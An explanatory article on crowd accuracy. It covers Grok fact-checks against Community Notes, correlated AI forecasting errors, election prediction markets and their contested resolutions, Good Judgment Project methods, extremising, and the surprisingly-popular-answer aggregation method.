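People who doubt a post can ask Grok about it in a public reply instead of waiting for a note, and they usually get an answer within about a minute. Wack and Warren took a 10 per cent random sample of such requests from January and February 2026, searching for phrases such as "is this true". After they excluded deleted posts and replies to other posts, 19,042 posts remained that Grok had judged true or false. Grok judged 51.4 per cent of them accurate.

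A visible note appeared on 7.0 per cent of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6 per cent of those it judged accurate. If Grok's judgements are correct, notes are more likely to appear on false posts than on accurate ones, but the great majority of false posts have no visible note. The 7.0 per cent is about a third of the rate for posts that AFP debunked, perhaps because anybody can ask Grok about any post, however obscure.

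Both percentages depend on Grok's verdicts, so its mistakes affect them. To check those verdicts, Wack and Warren had another AI system, Perplexity, judge a sample of the same posts. When Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. If Perplexity were always right and Grok's mistakes were unrelated to which posts got notes, the real figures would be about 8.7 and 0.3 per cent. Random mistakes by Grok would make the notes look less well targeted than they are.

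However, the mistakes may not be random, because Li and Bakker's program was using Grok for its research in January, so a note and Grok's verdict could sometimes contain the same error. A note can also be justified on a post that Grok rates as true. More than a third of the visible notes on such posts dealt with framing, missing context or minor details without disputing the central claim.

Grok also confirms accurate posts, which Community Notes cannot do publicly. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes in support of posts in the sample, and X's rules kept all of them hidden. People who doubt something true may therefore get an answer from Grok but not from Community Notes. But only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and nobody votes on them before they appear.

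### When many people consult the same model

A chatbot's advice can make an individual more accurate but the crowd less accurate, because everyone who follows the advice shares its mistakes. Asking different models helps only if they make different mistakes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the correlation. By the formula for averaging correlated errors, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models.

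This correlation does not by itself show that the models produce their forecasts in similar ways. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two people know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen, and each picks a random number between 40 and 60 per cent for every event. Both forecasts will be far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't, so the two people's errors will have a correlation of about 0.99 even though their forecasts are unrelated.

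Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but takes that range from earlier research. A fairer comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Spiro also looked for signs that such errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. From the start of that month to the following February, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts. They also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

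This is weak evidence that people resist a model's errors. If the real effect was as large as the one Spiro estimated, the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. The timing is a bigger problem. People made the second forecast about two months after ChatGPT appeared but before the models in the study came out, so they could not have copied those models. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since their combined forecasts had about half the average squared error of the best of the three models.

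If Community Notes raters take advice from the same AI model, they could appear to agree across the political divide when they are only following the model. Suppose the model approves of 90 per cent of accurate notes and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so its approval triples the odds that a note is accurate. If a left-wing and a right-wing rater were each that reliable and judged independently, approval from both would multiply the odds by 9. If both follow the model, their joint approval only triples the odds, and the same is true for 200 raters who follow it, even though the bridging rule would treat their approval as strong agreement.

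None of these studies measures how many raters consult a model before they vote. Wack and Warren cite a finding by Renault and colleagues that people who ask Grok to check posts lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. If raters follow the same pattern, the two sides would rely on different models. That would protect the bridging rule only to the extent that Grok and Perplexity make different mistakes. Their rate of agreement doesn't measure this, because two models can agree when both are wrong.

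## Paying for accuracy and giving better judges more weight

X doesn't pay people to rate notes, and its formula gives two raters with the same leniency and viewpoint equal weight, however well they judge. Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments reward people for being right and give some people's judgements more weight than others'. Both need questions that somebody can eventually settle, which excludes many of the posts people argue about online, but they are the best test of how far paying people and combining their judgements better can improve a crowd's accuracy.

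### From trades to a probability

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a candidate's victory costs 62 cents. Somebody who thinks the chance of victory is 70 per cent expects to gain 8 cents on each contract they buy. Somebody who thinks it is 50 per cent can buy the opposite contract for 38 cents and expect to gain 12 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody with money to spare thinks another trade is worthwhile. People then read a price of 62 cents as a probability of 62 per cent.

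The price in a prediction market can differ from the average of what traders believe, as the economist Charles Manski showed in work cited in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026). Suppose 100 traders have a dollar each and stake all of it. Sixty of them put the chance of an event at 65 per cent, and the other forty put it at 10 per cent. At a price of 60 cents, the sixty can buy exactly 100 contracts that pay if the event happens, and the forty, paying 40 cents each, can buy 100 that pay if it doesn't. The two sides match, so the market price is 60 cents, although the traders' average belief is 43 per cent. If they bet more cautiously, staking more the further the price was from their own estimate, the price could settle at 43 cents.

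Either way, people with more money at stake have more influence. This helps if they are also the people who know most.

### The 2024 presidential election

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent for something that happens scores 0.16, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

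Crane and Strumpf scored forecasts of the presidential race on each of the 30 days up to the election on 5 November 2024. The forecasts included those from Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract.

| Forecaster | Average chance given to Trump | Brier score | Score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
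| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.356 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 | 0.327 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Three poll-based models | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 | 0.25–0.26 |

Every market did better than every model, but all 30 days share one outcome. The last column, which follows from the other two, reverses the order. The scores mainly reflect which forecasts leaned furthest towards Trump, and we can't tell from a single election whether they were right to. The two exchanges also came first in the seven battleground states, but that adds little evidence because Trump won all of them.

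The 19 Senate races that Kalshi listed are better evidence, since each party won some of them. Kalshi and Polymarket both scored 0.090, FiveThirtyEight's model 0.094 and The Economist's model 0.108. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241. Kalshi opened those contracts only six days before the vote, and they drew $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million for its two main presidential contracts. Crane and Strumpf think that so little money gave traders too little reason to get the prices right, though they admit that the result could just reflect an unusually poor week.

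Their more original finding concerns who sets the price. Kalshi supplied its trading records with the names removed. About 86 per cent of the traders were men and half were under 30, unlike the balanced crowds in the news experiments. People who traded only once put 73 per cent of their money on Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 per cent of the volume, and the side they took had no relation to how their home area had voted. This suggests that the heaviest traders bet on what they expected rather than what they wanted. However, Kalshi's records don't include traders' party, and a young man who bets on elections may not vote like his neighbours.

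Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, reached a less favourable conclusion from more than 2,500 political contracts in the last five weeks of the same campaign. The market favoured the eventual outcome in 93 per cent of PredictIt's contracts, 78 per cent of Kalshi's and 67 per cent of Polymarket's. PredictIt was the least accurate market in the table above but ranks first here. Much of the gap between the markets comes from the questions they listed. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many niche bets, such as whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. Once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, though PredictIt stayed ahead. Contracts with more trading were not more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with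 Crane and Strumpf's explanation of the House races.

### What a price of 75 cents means

In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman objected that Clinton and Huang had used the wrong test. He argued for calibration, which means that events priced at 70 cents should happen 70 per cent of the time. He has a point, because if 100 contracts trade at 70 cents and 70 pay out, the prices were right even though the market favoured the wrong outcome 30 times.

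Calibration alone is too easy a test, though. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) reports that about 38 per cent of the contracts Kalshi had settled by the end of 2025 paid out. An exchange that priced them all at 38 cents would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless, because its prices would not have shown which contracts were more likely to pay out.

On some subjects, Kalshi's prices don't match how often contracts pay out. Le examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, political contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89 per cent of the time, and weather contracts at the same price about 69 per cent. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents. The analysis counts trades, so a few heavily traded elections may have shaped the political figures.

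In August 2026 the markets gave a candidate named Hong about a 95 per cent chance of winning a primary in Wisconsin, and Hong lost. One of Kalshi's founders replied, correctly, that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). A single result can neither refute nor confirm such a forecast, and this applies equally to the success in November 2024.

Clinton told DL News that he was more interested in whether prices responded to political news than in their accuracy. A Harris contract and a Trump contract should together have cost $1, because one of the two was going to win, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they didn't. Anyone who can buy both for 97 cents makes 3 cents whoever wins, so alert traders should close such gaps, although fees can make small ones unprofitable to trade on. Daily price changes on different exchanges were only weakly related. On Polymarket, the price often fell the day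 after it rose. Clinton concluded that traders were mostly reacting to one another.

A trader known as Théo at one point held more than 20 per cent of Polymarket's contracts on a Trump victory, and turned out to be right. But a price that one person can move so far partly reflects that person's opinion, as in the networks where everybody saw the central person's answer. Agreement between exchanges is not independent confirmation either. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the race and traced nearly 85 per cent of the new information in prices to two of them, Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair.

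Traders also put little money on the questions where forecasts would be most useful. About 90 per cent of the money traded on Kalshi is bet on sport, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). Traders neglect questions that are dull to bet on, much as volunteers on X neglect claims that are hard to check.

### Betting on the favourite

Betting on American football is a cleaner test of whether stakes remove a shared mistake. Bookmakers use a point spread to make uneven games interesting. If the spread is 7 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than 7, so bettors have to judge the margin of victory, not just who will win.

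In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans wager more than $20,000 on professional games over a season. The spreads were unfair to the favourites, so the underdog was usually the better bet. The fans still chose favourites more often, even when they knew that the spreads were unfair, and the bias grew as the season went on.

Suppose favourites win by 7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 13, and the spread is 10. The favourite then beats the spread only about 41 per cent of the time. If most fans pick the favourite in every game, the majority is wrong in 59 per cent of games, and asking more fans makes no difference. "Who will win?" is a simpler question than "Will they win by more than 10?", and fans seem to use their confident answer to the first as their answer to the second.

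When Simmons and colleagues instead asked for the point difference itself, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. A fan who expects the favorite to win by 7 can then see that a spread of 10 makes the underdog the better bet.

The bias might have been worse without money at stake, so the experiment doesn't show that paying for accuracy is useless. Counting picks also gives sceptics no extra weight, whereas in a market a few people who noticed the mistake could keep betting against it until the price moved. But the fans' picks were still biased even though they had a reason to get it right, plenty of practice and, in some cases, a warning.

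### Voting on what happened

Somebody also has to decide which contracts pay out. After an election, officials certify a result that nearly everyone accepts. On Polymarket, disputed outcomes go to the holders of a digital token called UMA. In March 2025 they settled a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April, in which people had traded more than $7 million. The procedure works as follows:

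1. Anybody can propose an outcome by putting down a bond of $750.
2. Anybody else can challenge the proposal.
3. If the dispute continues, UMA holders vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.
4. Those who vote with the winning side collect a reward, and those who don't pay a penalty.

Voters resolved a Polymarket bet on Ukraine as "yes" even though no agreement existed. The price of a "yes" contract rose from 9 cents to $1 between 24 and 25 March. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames a large holder who cast a substantial number of "yes" votes. Polymarket conceded that the result went "against the expectations of our users" but gave no refunds.

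Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a Polymarket user called Tenadome, who blamed negligence rather than an attack. According to Tenadome, the same large holders vote in every dispute, and most of them have ties to UMA's team and don't trade on Polymarket. Tenadome said that this time they ignored a clarification of the question so that they could collect their rewards and avoid the penalty. It is hard to tell from outside which account is right, but in both a few large holders decided the outcome.

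Weighting votes by token holdings can waste most of what a crowd knows. Suppose one person holds 40 per cent of the tokens and sixty others hold 1 per cent each. The sixty judge independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If everyone had one vote, the majority would almost certainly be right, whatever the large holder did. If votes are weighted by tokens and the large holder votes for the wrong answer, the right answer wins only if at least 51 of the sixty vote for it, which has about a 21 per cent chance of happening.

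Rewarding voters for siding with the winner then makes everybody else's votes less independent. A holder who is 90 per cent sure that there was no deal, but thinks "yes" has a 70 per cent chance of winning the vote, does better by voting "yes". X's Rating Impact score creates a similar temptation, though raters there lose only points.

The dispute also matters for measuring accuracy. The traders who set the price at 9 cents were right about Ukraine but misjudged how the vote would go. An analysis that treats official settlements as the truth, as Le's does, would count their price as a large error. Crane and Strumpf avoided this problem by using certified election results.

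Nobody seems to have counted how often such disputes are settled wrongly, but there has been at least one more since. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a bet on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform before the end of the year. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch, and the question went to a token vote. If people could bet on whether posts were misleading, such disputes would be routine.

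### Scoring, selecting and teaming forecasters

The Good Judgment Project tried to improve the forecasters as well as their incentives. From 2011 to 2015, the research agency of the US intelligence services held tournaments in which teams gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes an earlier study in which Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts.

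The project scored its forecasters with the Brier score, which rewards honesty. Suppose you believe that an event has probability q, but you report p. By your own reckoning, you should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

You can't change the last term, so you do best by making p equal to q. If you believe 70 per cent, you expect a score of 0.21 if you say so and 0.30 if you announce certainty. Unlike the UMA vote, this rule gives you no reason to guess what other people will say.

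The project also used scores to pick out its best forecasters, who became known as superforecasters. Selection works only if people who did well on past questions also do well on new ones. This was the case in the tournament, but barely so in Becker and colleagues' experiment. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists past performance in the same broad domain among the predictors of accuracy, along with time spent deliberating, more frequent forecast updates, and a one-hour training module.

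The project also put some forecasters into teams. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, in *The Good Judgment Project*, compared methods across more than 2,000 forecasters and found that both teams and prediction markets consistently did better than averages of forecasts by people working alone. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, makes the same case for teams in *Not So Fast*. It sells forecasts made this way, so it is not neutral, but the claim rests on randomised trials. Working in teams presumably spreads information faster than it spreads mistakes, at least among people who keep track of their accuracy.

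### Pushing the average away from 50 per cent

The last step was to adjust the combined forecast. Forecasters call this extremising, because it moves a probability closer to 0 or 100 per cent. One common version uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

final odds = (geometric mean of the forecasters' odds)^a

When the exponent a is 1, the combined forecast stays the same. Larger values push it further from 50 per cent. Suppose three people forecast 60, 70 and 80 per cent. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the cube root of their product, is 2.41, or about 71 per cent. With a = 2, the final odds are 2.41² = 5.81, or about 85 per cent.

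It makes sense for a combined forecast to be more confident than every one of the forecasters if they know different things. Suppose an event would be a coin toss without further evidence, and two people each hold a separate clue that raises the odds to 7 to 3, so both say 70 per cent. Somebody with both clues would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84 per cent, and setting a to 2 gives the same result. If both people hold the same clue, 70 per cent is already right, and extremising makes the combined forecast overconfident. The right value of a depends on how much of their information the forecasters share.

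*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a second reason for extremising. When the true chance is near 100 per cent, people have much more room to guess too low than too high. If the true chance is 95 per cent, and half the forecasters say 99 and half say 75, the ordinary average is 87. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 94.5, so this particular problem mostly disappears without extremising.

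Le's correction for political prices has the same form, apart from an adjustment for prices that run too high or too low overall. For contracts a week from settlement, it implies that *a* is about 1.83, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83 per cent. For weather contracts within two days of settlement, the values are below 1, so the prices should move towards 50 cents instead. A value that suits one kind of question can therefore reduce accuracy on another. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the related objection that *a* gives researchers one more number to tune until it fits past results.

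Extremising makes a forecast worse when the crowd's average is on the wrong side of 50 per cent. If the crowd gives an event a 30 per cent chance, a = 2 lowers that to about 16 per cent, and if the event then happens, the Brier score is 0.71 instead of 0.49.

### When good forecasters are wrong together

Good forecasters can also share a mistake, as recent forecasts about AI suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

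Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast among superforecasters, experts and the public, but AI had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

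These misses are correlated, because faster progress in AI raises all the scores and the revenue. A dozen forecasts that were too low may therefore reflect a single mistake about the speed of progress, which would be weak evidence against superforecasters in general. Some forecasts were also accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The same survey's forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. People who answer such surveys presumably follow AI more closely than most superforecasters do.

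Todd also predicted too little progress, and gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly a steady trend can raise a low score, since a rise from 10 to 20 per cent may take no longer than a rise from 2 to 4. Superforecasters may have made the same mistakes by taking "the outside view", which means starting from how similar cases usually turn out. AI Impacts lists this among the habits linked to accuracy. It is good advice for forecasting wars and elections, but it could mislead everybody who follows it when progress speeds up. If so, choosing forecasters for their record in geopolitics would select people who make the same mistake, and averaging their forecasts would not remove it.

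### Answers that are more popular than expected

All these methods need past results, either to pay people or to decide whom to trust. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed one that needs none. Everyone answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

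Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes have no reason to expect disagreement, so they predict that nearly everyone will say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg realise that many others don't, so they also predict many yes votes. The actual share of yes votes then falls short of the predicted share, and "no" wins as the surprisingly popular answer.

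Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict others' answers. Prelec and colleagues show this with two imaginary crowds of perfectly rational people. One judges whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it isn't, and the other judges whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
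| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for both questions, so any rule that uses only those must give both the same answer and get one wrong. A rule that also uses the predictions can tell the two questions apart.

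In tests on 490 items, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The gain was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge.

The choice of items favoured the method. Every question about capitals named the largest city in the state, which could mislead people in the same way as the Philadelphia question. Prelec and colleagues also chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. The 490 items included 50 capitals three times and 90 artworks twice, so only 300 were different. Each group of respondents had between 12 and 51 people.

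The artworks are a more natural test. Art professionals had to say whether each piece was worth more than $30,000. They knew that most art isn't, so they leaned towards the lower answer, and voting counted that shared knowledge again for every voter. For a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of being right, and the majority had only a 10 per cent chance. The new method in effect chose the higher answer once about a quarter of the votes supported it.

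The method fails when the evidence available to the crowd is incomplete or misleading. It selects the answer that best fits what people know, so it has no informed minority to draw on if nobody has heard of Harrisburg. Jurors who have all watched the same footage of the murderer's double would still convict an innocent man. If people have no idea what others think and all predict an even split, the method gives the same result as an ordinary majority vote.

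The method could also fail on political rumours. Suppose 12 per cent of people believe a false story about a vaccine, but on average people predict that only 5 per cent will. The story is then surprisingly popular, so the method would classify it as true. The proof rules this out by assuming that people know how many would believe the story if it were true and how many if it were false. On divisive subjects, people may know neither. None of the 490 items was a political claim.
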